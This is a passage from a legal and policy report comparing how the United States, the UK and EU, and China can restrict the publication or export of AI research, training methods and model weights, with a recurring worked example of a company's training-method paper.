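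Congress could define some other categories much better, such as working attacks on ciphers that banks still use. Officials could name the ciphers, experts could test the attacks, and the reason for secrecy would mostly end once people had replaced the ciphers. Complete instructions for making a dangerous virus might be another such category. But these categories would leave out most of the research that Scher and colleagues want to stop. They also cover cases where the government already has its best chance of getting an injunction, so a new law would add less.

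### What a lawful statute would need

Congress would have to say plainly that an agency may forbid private people to publish, and whether that power covers papers, code and weights. The major questions doctrine requires clear authorization, and since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress could also help the government by making findings about the danger, as it did before *Humanitarian Law Project*, and by expressly authorizing injunctions, a possibility Justice White left open in the Pentagon Papers case.

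The categories would have to be clearly defined, because people could go to prison for getting them wrong. A researcher about to post a draft could not tell whether it would "materially advance toward ASI". Making research secret from the moment it is created adds to the problem, since the duty of secrecy applies before any official has seen the work. An order naming a particular result would give much clearer notice.

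Mark and Scher worry more that rulemaking is too slow. Agencies usually take public comments on a proposed rule for 30 to 60 days, and the White House budget office can spend up to 90 days reviewing the proposal and another 90 on the final version. A separate approval process for the forms an agency uses to collect information can take more than 200 days. They want Congress to exempt the agency from all of these requirements. An exemption would let officials keep up with the field, but it would also let them change what counts as a crime with little warning. Congress could limit that risk by setting the outer bounds of each category in the statute and letting the agency quickly adjust only the details within them.

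Deadlines and court review could follow *Freedman*. The agency might have two weeks to object to a draft and would then have to go to court and prove its case. Orders should also expire with no option to renew, unlike patent secrecy orders. If the computing power needed for a given result falls threefold each year, other researchers will match a tenfold reduction in about two years, so a longer order would protect very little.

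The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property. An essay in Lawfare finds little guidance on which rules would restrict a company so much that the government must pay. *Monsanto* and a later case won by the tobacco company Philip Morris concerned officials who might reveal a company's secrets, whereas a classification order would keep them secret. A company that could still use its method in its own products would lose fairly little, but its claim to compensation would be much stronger if the order also stopped it from using or licensing the method.

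Courts might still find a statute with all these features to be an unconstitutional prior restraint when the government applied it to papers. Mark and Scher think the government would need hard evidence of danger, which they did not see in September 2025. The weaknesses that AI models have since found in widely used encryption would help justify a category for cryptography, but they provide little evidence about the danger of a cheaper training method.

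### A license for weights

The government would have a better chance of defending a license requirement for releasing weights, partly because weights may not be speech. According to one essay in Lawfare, limits on transmitting weights are lawful because they target what weights do, and weights generally express nothing. Vagle's proposal avoids the dispute over speech by including First Amendment protections in any licensing regime.

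This is sensible advice. If weights turn out not to be speech, the government will have spent some extra time and done some extra paperwork. If weights are speech and Congress has left the protections out, a court could strike down the whole scheme, perhaps just when officials need it. Mark and Scher similarly advise lawmakers to assume a high level of protection. The main drawback is that a judge might wrongly allow a dangerous release, which nobody could undo. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring a pause of a few days before the release while the government appeals.

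Careful drafting is even more important because, as *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues, Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

### Costs of secrecy

Even if a classification law were constitutional, it would make mistakes harder to catch, including the government's own. When officials treated Fable as unusually dangerous in June 2026, Anthropic could answer by publishing its tests of eight other models. Under a classification law, it might have had to keep those results secret. Officials could also end up suppressing safety research, because a method that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable too. Scher warns that, without safeguards, governments could misuse some of the 28 verification measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

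Foreign researchers would lose the most, because ordinarily only US citizens can get a security clearance. As with the NSA's draft rules, they could lose the right to read their own work, and some would presumably leave and take their knowledge with them.

A US law would also not stop laboratories abroad from making the same discovery. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai released comparable models that anyone could download around the time of the June export order, though it accepts that a control can still cause some delay. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They therefore want a treaty, and their estimate is a good argument against a purely American law on training methods. A few months of secrecy could be enough to justify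 classifying an attack on a cipher that banks are already replacing, but probably not a general method that others are likely to find anyway.

### The running example

The paper and code would fall within the first category of the draft treaty because the method cuts computing needs tenfold. The treaty would also have prohibited the company from training the model, because training took 200 times the permitted number of operations. Under a US classification statute covering training methods, the company might have to submit its work and wait, and its two foreign authors could lose access to their own paper. The company would still have a good chance of defeating a lasting order against the paper and code. That chance would be smaller than it is now, because the government could rely on findings by Congress and an express power to seek injunctions. A license requirement for the weights would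 be more likely to survive a court challenge.

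## Controls on scientific publication in the UK and the EU

European export rules resemble the American ones but treat publication differently. The US fundamental research exclusion covers results that researchers intend to publish, while the European exemptions cover only information that is already public and research with no practical aim. A scientist in Europe with a new and useful result on a controlled subject may therefore need a license to publish it. The Dutch government demanded such a license in 2012 for a paper on bird flu. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, calls it the first case in Europe of a scientist needing an export permit before submitting a manuscript to an international journal.

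### What the EU counts as an export

Regulation (EU) 2021/821, the EU's dual-use regulation, applies directly in all 27 member states, though national authorities issue licenses. Its Annex I lists the items that require a license to export from the EU. Moving these items between member states usually requires no license, except for a short list of especially sensitive ones.

Lawyers call the export of know-how, as opposed to goods, intangible technology transfer. Under the regulation, a person exports software or technology by emailing it to someone outside the EU, describing it to them over the phone, or "making [it] available in an electronic form" to people there. Posting a file on a public website seems to fit the last of these. *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), a non-binding guide for universities and other research bodies, lists publishing articles and speaking at conferences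 among the activities that can require a license.

The definition of controlled technology is fairly narrow. Outside the nuclear category, it covers only information that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance stated in the list. For example, the list includes certain chips that convert analog signals to digital at a resolution of at least 16 bits and a rate of more than 65 million samples a second. A document that explains how to reach that speed, but not that resolution, is not controlled. The Commission therefore expects few papers to be controlled in their entirety. Authors need a license only for the passages that meet the definition.

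### Basic research and the public domain

The regulation exempts technology that results from "basic scientific research", meaning work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The Commission suggests judging this partly by technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that NASA developed to measure how close an invention is to practical use. Results from levels 1 and 2 generally count as basic research, results from levels 3 and 4 depend on the case, and results from higher levels do not count. Industry funding suggests that research is not basic, though the Commission accepts that companies sometimes fund fundamental work without conditions. The exemption covers technology but not software, so it does not apply to the release of controlled source code.

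The other main exemption is for software or technology "in the public domain", which the regulation defines as material that "has been made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The Commission reads this literally, so the exemption does not cover an author who plans to publish a controlled method that is not yet public, and publishing it without a license could be a violation. Once the method is public, other researchers may repeat it freely.

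The Commission gives the example of a researcher whose article for an American journal contains controlled technology for signal analyzers. A general license allows exports of this technology to the United States, but the researcher cannot use it because people in other countries will also read the article. The Commission advises asking the national authority whether it would be enough to remove the controlled passages or limit who can see them. If not, the researcher has to apply for an individual license.

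### Unlisted items and recent changes to the lists

National authorities can also require a license for items not listed in Annex I. Under Article 4, the "catch-all" clause, they can do so if an item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as a part for illegally exported military equipment. Article 5 covers unlisted surveillance tools that might be used for repression. Article 9 lets a member state control other unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights, and several states have used it to write their own control lists.

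Article 4 is the closest EU equivalent to the is-informed letter that the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic. Officials would struggle to use it against a publication meant for everyone, because they have to identify a particular kind of end use. It is also unclear how far the military-use clause applies to China, since the EU's arms embargo on China rests on a 1989 political declaration.

The European Union (2025) replaced all of Annex I, effective November 15, 2025. The new version added quantum computers, more chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips. Some governments had already controlled such items nationally, including the Netherlands, which has restricted exports of certain chipmaking machines since 2023. None of these lists appears to include AI training methods or model weights, so a paper on how to design a listed chip is much more likely to need a license than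 a paper on how to train a model. The EU revises its list about once a year, so an author should check the current version.

### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. About 60 percent of the people known to have caught H5N1 had died, but the virus did not spread easily from person to person. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted a similar one to *Nature*.

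The US National Institutes of Health had funded both projects. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee that advises the US government, recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. According to the government's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), officials passed this advice on to the authors and journals as "non-binding recommendations". The officials also began planning a way to give the full details to scientists who needed them.

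Most experts at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February 2012 thought such a system would be unworkable and favored publishing the papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the NSABB reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its position. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. NSABB's *March 29‐30, 2012 Meeting of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* (2012) explains that the revised papers did not seem to enable immediate misuse, and that new evidence suggested knowledge of the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The US government accepted the advice on April 20.

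The Dutch government had meanwhile found its own legal power. Annex I listed H5N1 and the technology for producing it. On March 8 Henk Bleker, the minister responsible for export licenses, told parliament that publishing the paper in *Science* would be an export. He provisionally took the same view of publishing in a Dutch or other European journal, because people outside Europe would also read it. But after talking to his German and British counterparts, he admitted that opinions differed. According to the transcript, Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2012), one member of parliament said that by this logic Fouchier would need a license to publish in the *Barneveldse Krant*, a local newspaper.

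Bleker's ministry had already licensed Fouchier's team to discuss the details at the WHO meeting. The license covered 19 people, identified by name and position. The team had to collect any documents at the end, and a Dutch official supervised.

Fouchier at first refused to apply for a license to publish, saying, "We are convinced we do not need one" (CIDRAP News, *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*). But he risked up to six years in prison, so he applied under protest on April 24 and received the license three days later. Kawaoka's paper came out on May 2 and Fouchier's on June 22, a gap that the European Society for Virology (2015) attributes to the license requirement.

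### The Dutch court rulings

Erasmus went to court to establish that Fouchier had never needed a license. Charatsis summarizes the arguments in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*. Fouchier's side argued that the project was basic research into how flu viruses become airborne, and that its methods had been public since 2000. The government replied that the individual experiments had practical goals even if the overall aim was fundamental. It also argued that known methods can produce new results, and that the journals would not have accepted the papers if the results had not been new.

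In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It held that making the virus airborne was a practical goal and that the team's choices had led to entirely new results, so neither exemption applied. The judges interpreted the exemptions strictly because the regulation exists mainly to stop the spread of weapons. They accepted that licensing could harm science by delaying papers but gave security priority. The court also held that scientists may not decide for themselves whether their work is basic research, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013).

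The appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015 without deciding whether the research was basic. It held that the Haarlem court should not have heard the case, because Fouchier had received his license without conditions and had nothing left to gain.

The litigation therefore did not settle the meaning of "basic research". The Dutch biosecurity researcher Koos van der Bruggen said in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that most people still thought a license was necessary. He thought a scientist who wanted a ruling would have to go to court, either before applying for a license or after being refused one. Few are likely to try, because accepting a license is usually much quicker than suing over whether it was needed.

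The Haarlem court's reasoning would leave the exemption covering little research. Nearly every experiment, including many that only test a theory, has a practical goal in the sense that someone is trying to make something happen. But Fouchier's approach would let almost any author escape the rules by describing the project's purpose in general terms. The definition doesn't resolve this conflict, and the Commission's later guidance clarifies it only somewhat.

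A strict reading would also create a lot of work for officials. Charatsis cites the European Society for Virology's estimate that Dutch scientists alone publish about 100 papers a year containing information on listed pathogens. Enemark proposes letting officials who are unsure about a paper license its release to selected recipients, as the Dutch did for the WHO meeting. That might work for a few flu laboratories, but it would be much harder for AI, where thousands of researchers could make a plausible case for seeing a new training method.

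### Export law in the UK

After Brexit, Great Britain kept a version of the EU's older dual-use regulation, while the EU's current regulation still applies in Northern Ireland. The UK's *Export Control Act 2002* lets ministers make orders controlling exports and transfers of technology. Section 8 forbids any order that has the effect of regulating "the communication of information in the ordinary course of scientific research" or the release of information to the public, unless the interference is "necessary (and no more than is necessary)".

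The US export regulations have no exact equivalent to section 8, but the protection it gives research is limited. The minister who makes an order decides whether it is necessary, based on the circumstances at the time. The section also limits only general orders, not decisions about particular licenses. A scientist could ask a court to review an order or a licensing decision, though the judge would probably give considerable weight to the government's view of a security risk.

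*The Export Control Order 2008* has exemptions much like the EU's, for technology in the public domain, for the minimum needed in a patent application, and for transfers "in the course of basic scientific research". The government's guidance, *Export controls applying to academic research*, describes basic research as work done "solely" to gain new knowledge, but the order's definition, as Imperial College London quotes it for its staff, says "principally". Only the order has legal force, so a project with a secondary practical purpose could still qualify. Imperial also warns that publishing controlled technology to escape the controls might be a crime, which is close to the Commission's position.

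Neither exemption applies if there are concerns about weapons of mass destruction. Since 2022 the British government has also been able to tell an exporter that an unlisted item needs a license because it may be meant for military, police or security forces in China. This power resembles the American is-informed letter more closely than the EU's clause does. The UK added quantum computers and some advanced chip technology to its national controls in 2024, but no entry appears to mention model weights.

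### British secrecy powers

Section 22 of the Patents Act 1977 works much like the US Invention Secrecy Act. The head of the patent office can forbid publication of a patent application if its contents might harm national security, and anyone who disobeys can go to prison for up to two years. A minister must review the order within nine months of filing and at least once a year after that. As in the United States, these orders do not affect inventors who never apply for a patent.

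The Official Secrets Act 1989 mainly covers government employees and contractors. Other people can commit an offense by passing on certain protected information that came from a government employee or contractor, such as a leaked defense document. The Act does not cover what a company discovers on its own, but it could cover a confidential government assessment of the company's model if the assessment dealt with defense or intelligence.

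The National Security Act 2023 could in theory apply to private research, because the "protected information" covered by section 1 need not come from the government. It includes any information to which access is restricted, or could reasonably be expected to be restricted, to protect the UK's safety or interests. Someone who discloses it can go to prison for life if prosecutors show that the person had a purpose they knew, or should have known, was harmful to the UK, and was acting for a foreign power or meant to benefit one. A company that publishes a paper to attract customers and recruits meets neither condition. The Act also punishes people who pass trade secrets to a foreign power without permission, which helps AI companies stop their own staff from leaking unpublished methods.

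The UK government can also block some deals under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. In 2022 it used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing.

Officials also rely on cooperation. A committee of officials and journalists uses standing notices to ask editors to seek advice before publishing on subjects such as nuclear weapons and intelligence operations. Editors may ignore the notices without penalty. The text of the notices is public, unlike that of the NSA's request to American AI companies.

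The UK also vets many foreign postgraduate students and researchers before they can work on sensitive subjects, including parts of computer science. Citizens of EU countries, the United States and a few other allies are exempt. The vetting does not limit what laboratories publish.

### Freedom of expression in Europe

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the UK and every EU member state, protects the freedom to receive and impart information. A government may restrict that freedom if the restriction has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim such as national security, and is "necessary in a democratic society". Judges assess necessity mainly by asking whether the restriction is proportionate to the danger.

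The leading case on prior restraint concerned *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of Peter Wright, a former officer of the British security service MI5. In 1986 British courts temporarily barred the *Observer* and the *Guardian* from publishing Wright's allegations. The book went on sale in the United States in July 1987, but the orders stayed in force until October 1988. In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights held by 14 votes to 10 that the restrictions were justified before the American publication, and unanimously that they violated Article 10 afterwards, because the information was no longer secret.

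The court wrote that prior restraints call for "the most careful scrutiny", but it did not require anything like the near-certain and immediate harm that Justice Stewart demanded. It accepted a one-year ban on publication by the newspapers. A European government would therefore have a better chance than an American one of delaying a dangerous paper, as long as the contents were still secret. However, Wright had owed the government a duty of confidence, which an independent researcher does not owe.

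In *Hertel v. Switzerland* (1998), the same court protected a scientist who had no such duty. Manufacturers had sued Hans Ulrich Hertel for unfair competition, and Swiss judges had forbidden him to state that food from microwave ovens endangers health. The European court found a violation of Article 10, even though Hertel held a minority view. The case involved commercial interests, so it gives little indication of how the court would treat a paper that could help someone build a weapon.

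Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and academic freedom "shall be respected". Member states must follow the Charter when they apply EU law, including the dual-use regulation. Governments can still limit these rights through proportionate laws, and the European Commission maintains that academic freedom does not exempt researchers from export controls. The Charter no longer applies in the UK as it did before Brexit.

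British judges apply Article 10 through the Human Rights Act 1998. They can strike down an export order that violates Article 10, but they can only declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with it, which leaves the Act in force. Under the Human Rights Act, judges also may not block a publication before trial unless the party seeking the order is likely to win.

### The running example

If the company in the running example were based in the UK or the EU, it could probably publish all three items without an export license, because no control list appears to cover them. Unlike the United States, neither the UK nor the EU has a general deemed-export rule, so the company could explain the method to its two foreign authors in its own office, unless it had reason to worry about weapons or military use. In the EU, the weights would also come under the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose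 model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The company would have to notify the Commission and take steps to assess and reduce the risks, but the Act does not by itself forbid releasing the weights.

The company would need a license to publish if a European government put efficient training methods on its control list. A tenfold cut in computing power is a practical goal, so the basic research exemption would probably not cover the paper, and it could never cover the code. The public domain exemption would not apply before release. Under current US rules, by contrast, the company could publish a listed method without a license. If the European government refused a license, the company could argue in court that the refusal was disproportionate, but it would not have the strong presumption against prior restraints that applies in the United States.

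## Controls on publishing and exporting AI research in China

Chinese officials can declare private research secret, which US officials generally cannot do. Chinese courts cannot strike down a statute for violating freedom of speech. Yet several leading Chinese AI companies release the weights of their best models for free. Officials have so far used their powers over AI mainly to stop foreign buyers from acquiring technology. In October 2026 they proposed export licensing that would also cover some open releases.

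### State secrets and private research

China's national legislature revised the Law on Guarding State Secrets in February 2024. The law defines state secrets as matters with "a vital bearing on national security and interests" that only a limited number of people may know for a given time (*Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets*, trans. LexisNexis China, 2024). It lists science and technology among the subjects that state secrets can cover. A government body with classification authority must identify the secret through a legal procedure, but the state need not own the information or have paid for it.

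Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* advises that the revision mainly affects government agencies and businesses with access to state secrets. A company with no government work could still come under separate 2015 rules on scientific secrets. Under those rules, officials should classify a scientific matter if disclosing it could weaken national defense or reduce the country's technological competitiveness. An organization or individual who produces such a result is supposed to protect it first and then ask the responsible authority to classify it. This resembles the American idea that nuclear information is born secret, but it applies to every field of science. The rules bar officials from classifying anything already public in China or abroad.

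Leaking a state secret carries up to seven years in prison, and China's Supreme People's Court has confirmed that posting one online can count as a leak. Unlawfully giving a secret to a foreign organization can lead to life in prison or, in the most serious cases, the death penalty.

Requiring a legal procedure protects researchers less than it seems to, because secrecy officials can certify during a criminal case that the information was a state secret. Xue Feng, an American geologist, arranged the purchase of a commercial database on Chinese oil wells. Officials reportedly classified the data only after the sale, and a Beijing court sentenced him to eight years in prison in 2010.

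The 2024 revision also added "work secrets", matters that are not state secrets but whose disclosure would have an adverse effect. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* notes that the law does not clearly define the term. According to Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, the duty to protect work secrets falls mainly on government bodies, not on businesses or the public. An official who receives a company's unpublished results might have to treat them as a work secret, but that should not stop the company from publishing them.

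### The Export Control Law

The Export Control Law of 2020 and the dual-use regulations of 2024 cover goods, services and technology with military uses, whoever owns them. The Ministry of Commerce licenses dual-use items. Exports include both transfers of controlled items out of China and the supply of those items by a Chinese person to a foreign organization or individual. The rule on supplying foreigners resembles the American deemed-export rule.

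The control list does not appear to include AI training methods or model weights. The ministry can, with higher-level approval, control an unlisted item for up to two years at a time. It can also notify an exporter that a particular unlisted export needs a license because it poses a security risk, much as BIS does with an is-informed letter.

The law has no general exemption for publication. A 2025 announcement on rare-earth technology is the clearest sign of how officials might treat publication. It exempted basic research and technology already in the public domain, but made it punishable to disclose controlled technology to the public without a license. CTILS's *Chambers Global Practice Guides* (2026) reports that China suspended the announcement and related measures until November 10, 2026, after trade talks with the United States. The announcement never covered AI, though officials could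 use the same wording in an AI control.

An unlicensed export can bring a fine of five to ten times its value. If the export has little or no value, as with a free release, the fine is 500,000 to 5 million yuan (roughly $70,000 to $700,000). Serious cases can also lead to prosecution.

### The technology export catalogue

The ministry shares responsibility with the Ministry of Science and Technology for a second list, the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which includes many commercially important technologies with no obvious military use. Nobody may export a prohibited technology, and exporting a restricted one requires a license, according to the Shanghai government's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025). For restricted technologies, the exporter needs preliminary permission before negotiating and a final permit before the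 transfer, the Taipei Times (2020) reported.

China's technology export catalogue clearly covers private work and mainly affects companies. Its AI entries include some speech technologies and personalized content recommendation. The underlying regulations define an export as a transfer out of China through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. This definition fits a sale or a license much better than a paper on a public website. Violators can be fined one to five times their illegal income or prosecuted for offenses such as smuggling.

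On October 16, 2026, the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The Ministry of Commerce's Announcement No. 48 (2026) groups the AI entries under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. According to Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press report, the draft would:

- prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data;
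- prohibit exporting agents designed for highly sensitive settings, such as national defense;
- restrict models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) or with certain world-leading abilities.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters.

The draft controls would not cover technology already made public through open-source release or an academic paper, according to a ministry spokesperson in CCTV News' *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Catalogue* (2026). However, open-sourcing AI technology appears in a list of exports that qualify for automatic licenses, which officials would issue more or less on request. The ministry therefore regards an open release of restricted technology as an export, even though it plans to allow it.

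The spokesperson did not address the first paper published on a restricted technique. Its author might need a license to publish it, even though its contents are public and exempt once published. European exporters face a similar problem with the public domain exemption. It would be odd for the ministry to license open weights automatically and treat a paper more strictly, but the published explanation does not rule that out.

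The ministry has a much narrower view of when access counts as an export than the US Commerce Department did in its June letter to Anthropic. A Chinese company could let foreigners use a restricted model through an API, a website or an app without exporting the model. Installing the model on servers abroad would be an export, but automatic licenses would be available for lower-risk arrangements, such as using the company's own overseas cloud.

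The comment period ended on November 15, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final version. A temporary requirement, in effect since the day of the announcement, obliges companies to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an October 22 state-media report that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases and overseas licensing.

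### Data and patents

The Data Security Law of 2021 matters most to a researcher who wants to release a dataset. It applies to private companies and restricts sending "important data" abroad. Important data are those that could endanger national security or the public interest if leaked or misused. Government departments and local authorities decide which data qualify, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, assesses proposed transfers. Posting such data on a public website would presumably count as sending them abroad. The maximum fine is 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million.

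In 2024 the regulator eased the rules. A company no longer has to seek an assessment for important data unless officials have told the company, or announced publicly, that the data are important. Data from academic cooperation are also exempt if they include no important or personal data. An ordinary paper on a training method should therefore cause no difficulty. Model weights are a less certain case because a model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data, and one trained on hospital records might reveal some of them.

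Anyone who makes an invention in China must ask the national patent office for a secrecy review before seeking a patent abroad. The rule applies to private companies and to foreigners working in China. An applicant who skips the review loses the right to a Chinese patent on the invention and can face prosecution if the application discloses a state secret.

Publishing a paper does not trigger this review. But Chinese patent law, unlike American law, has no general grace period for inventors who publish first, so a company that wants a Chinese patent normally files before publishing. Before the invention becomes public, the patent office can examine whether it needs to be kept secret.

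### The 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities

China directly restricts security findings about flaws in software and other network products. Three agencies, led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), issued rules on these flaws in July 2021. The rules took effect that September and cover private companies and individual researchers.

A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within two days. Someone who finds a flaw in another company's product is encouraged, but not required, to report it to the government, and faces strict limits on publishing it. Suppose an AI model at a Shanghai laboratory finds a flaw in an American database program. The laboratory may tell the American company, but it may not give unpublished details to any other organization or person abroad. It must wait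 for a fix before publishing. If it thinks the public needs to know sooner, it must consult the American company and report to the MIIT and the police ministry, which assess the risk. It may never publish a program designed to exploit the flaw.

When the rules took effect, the fine for unlawful publication ranged from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and officials could also suspend a company's business. Some of these limits resemble the voluntary practice of careful researchers, who usually give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish. The ban on telling other foreigners is harder to explain as protection for users, because a foreign company that relies on the database might need a warning.

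In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business reported a very serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program, to the American foundation that maintains it. Chinese newspapers reported the next month that the MIIT had suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw. The rules did not clearly require Alibaba to do so, since Log4j was not its product. Other companies could reasonably conclude that officials expect to hear about major flaws early, even when the rules don't clearly require it.

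Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the reporting duty had probably helped Chinese government hackers use more previously unknown flaws, though its evidence was mostly the timing of the increase. In 2023 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced how reports to the MIIT can reach bodies connected with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Intelligence officers therefore have the opportunity to exploit the reports, but the research doesn't show how often they do.

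The October draft would also restrict the export of technology that uses AI to find vulnerabilities and prohibit the export of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code. A laboratory in Shanghai might then need a license to share the tool that found the database flaw, as well as having to follow the rules on the flaw itself.

### TikTok and Manus

The catalogue's best-known use came in August 2020, when President Trump was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. On August 28 the two ministries revised the catalogue for the first time since 2008 and added personalized recommendation technology, which TikTok depends on. They did not name ByteDance, but the next day the state news agency Xinhua quoted a trade professor who advised the company to consider suspending the sale talks. ByteDance promised to comply with the new rules, and the sale did not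 go through. The catalogue was only one obstacle, since American judges were also blocking Trump's restrictions.

Manus is a more direct case because Chinese officials undid Meta's purchase of the company after it was completed. The founders built an AI agent at a company with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, then moved the business to Singapore in 2025 and laid off staff in China. Meta bought Manus that December for more than $2 billion, and Chinese authorities began an investigation soon after.

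The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). By June, Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order* (2026). On August 11, Manus announced that it would operate independently again and delete some users' data. Meta maintained that the purchase had complied with the law.

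The commission runs China's security reviews of foreign investment, so the order was probably based on investment law and not on the export catalogue. The order did not forbid anyone to publish research, but it shows that the government may still be able to control technology developed in China after a company moves its headquarters abroad, particularly if the founders or their families still have ties to China.

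### Reported travel limits

The evidence for limits on AI researchers' travel is weaker because it comes mainly from press reports with unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. According to The Information, a technology news site, some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. The government has not published any such instruction.

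Officials have legal powers they could use to keep AI researchers in China. People whose jobs give them access to state secrets need approval to leave the country, and the law on entry and exit lets officials stop a citizen whose departure might endanger national security or interests. Keeping researchers in the country prevents them from talking to people at foreign conferences and makes it harder for them to take jobs abroad, but it does not stop them from publishing papers.

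### Open weights under tighter supervision

Chinese laboratories have kept publishing despite these powers. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 and described the model's training in the journal *Nature* that September. Moonshot and Z.ai were still releasing open models in mid-2026.

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for countries to "encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against treating this as settled policy, because Xi also called for security and control in the same speech. The October draft fits Webster's reading, since it promises open releases an easy route but requires companies to tell the ministry about some of them first. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is not cutting off the supply of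 open models now but is making clear that it can.

Thorbecke's view seems right. An automatic license is a small burden on a company as long as officials keep issuing it automatically. But once companies are used to filing before each release, the ministry will know about each one in advance and could move a model into the ordinary licensing process without building a new system.

### What an author can do about a refusal

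China's constitution protects freedom of speech and the freedom to do scientific research. But courts cannot use it to strike down a law, and they have no equivalent of the American presumption against prior restraints. A citizen may suggest that the national legislature's standing committee review a regulation, but cannot require the committee to act.

The remedy depends on which law officials used. A company refused a license under the Export Control Law can ask for administrative reconsideration, and the result is final. Under the regulations behind the catalogue, a company can ask for reconsideration or go to court. Decisions in security reviews of foreign investment are final, so Meta would have had little to appeal. Disputes about classifying state secrets go to secrecy officials, and an outside author has no clear right to sue.

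Even where a company can sue, a judge is unlikely to question a ministry's judgment about national security. The company would probably do better to negotiate beforehand, as it would with many American agencies, but in China it would lack a credible threat of a lawsuit to strengthen its position.

### The running example

If the company were in China, officials could classify the training method as a scientific secret before publication, arguing that giving away a tenfold saving would make the country less competitive in technology. They have not publicly done this to any comparable AI paper. If the method were not classified, the company could probably publish the paper and code after checking the draft catalogue for training methods. If the weights meet the draft's thresholds for size or ability, the company should register before releasing them and would later need an automatic license.

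The two foreign authors could normally work on the method in the company's Chinese office, because the catalogue covers transfers out of China. They would lose access if officials classified the method. Offering the model abroad as a paid service would not be an export, although a service for the Chinese public would have to follow separate rules on generative AI. If ordered to stay silent, the company could challenge the order under the First Amendment in the United States, or argue in Europe that it was disproportionate. In China, whether the company could publish would depend mostly on whether officials were willing to let it.
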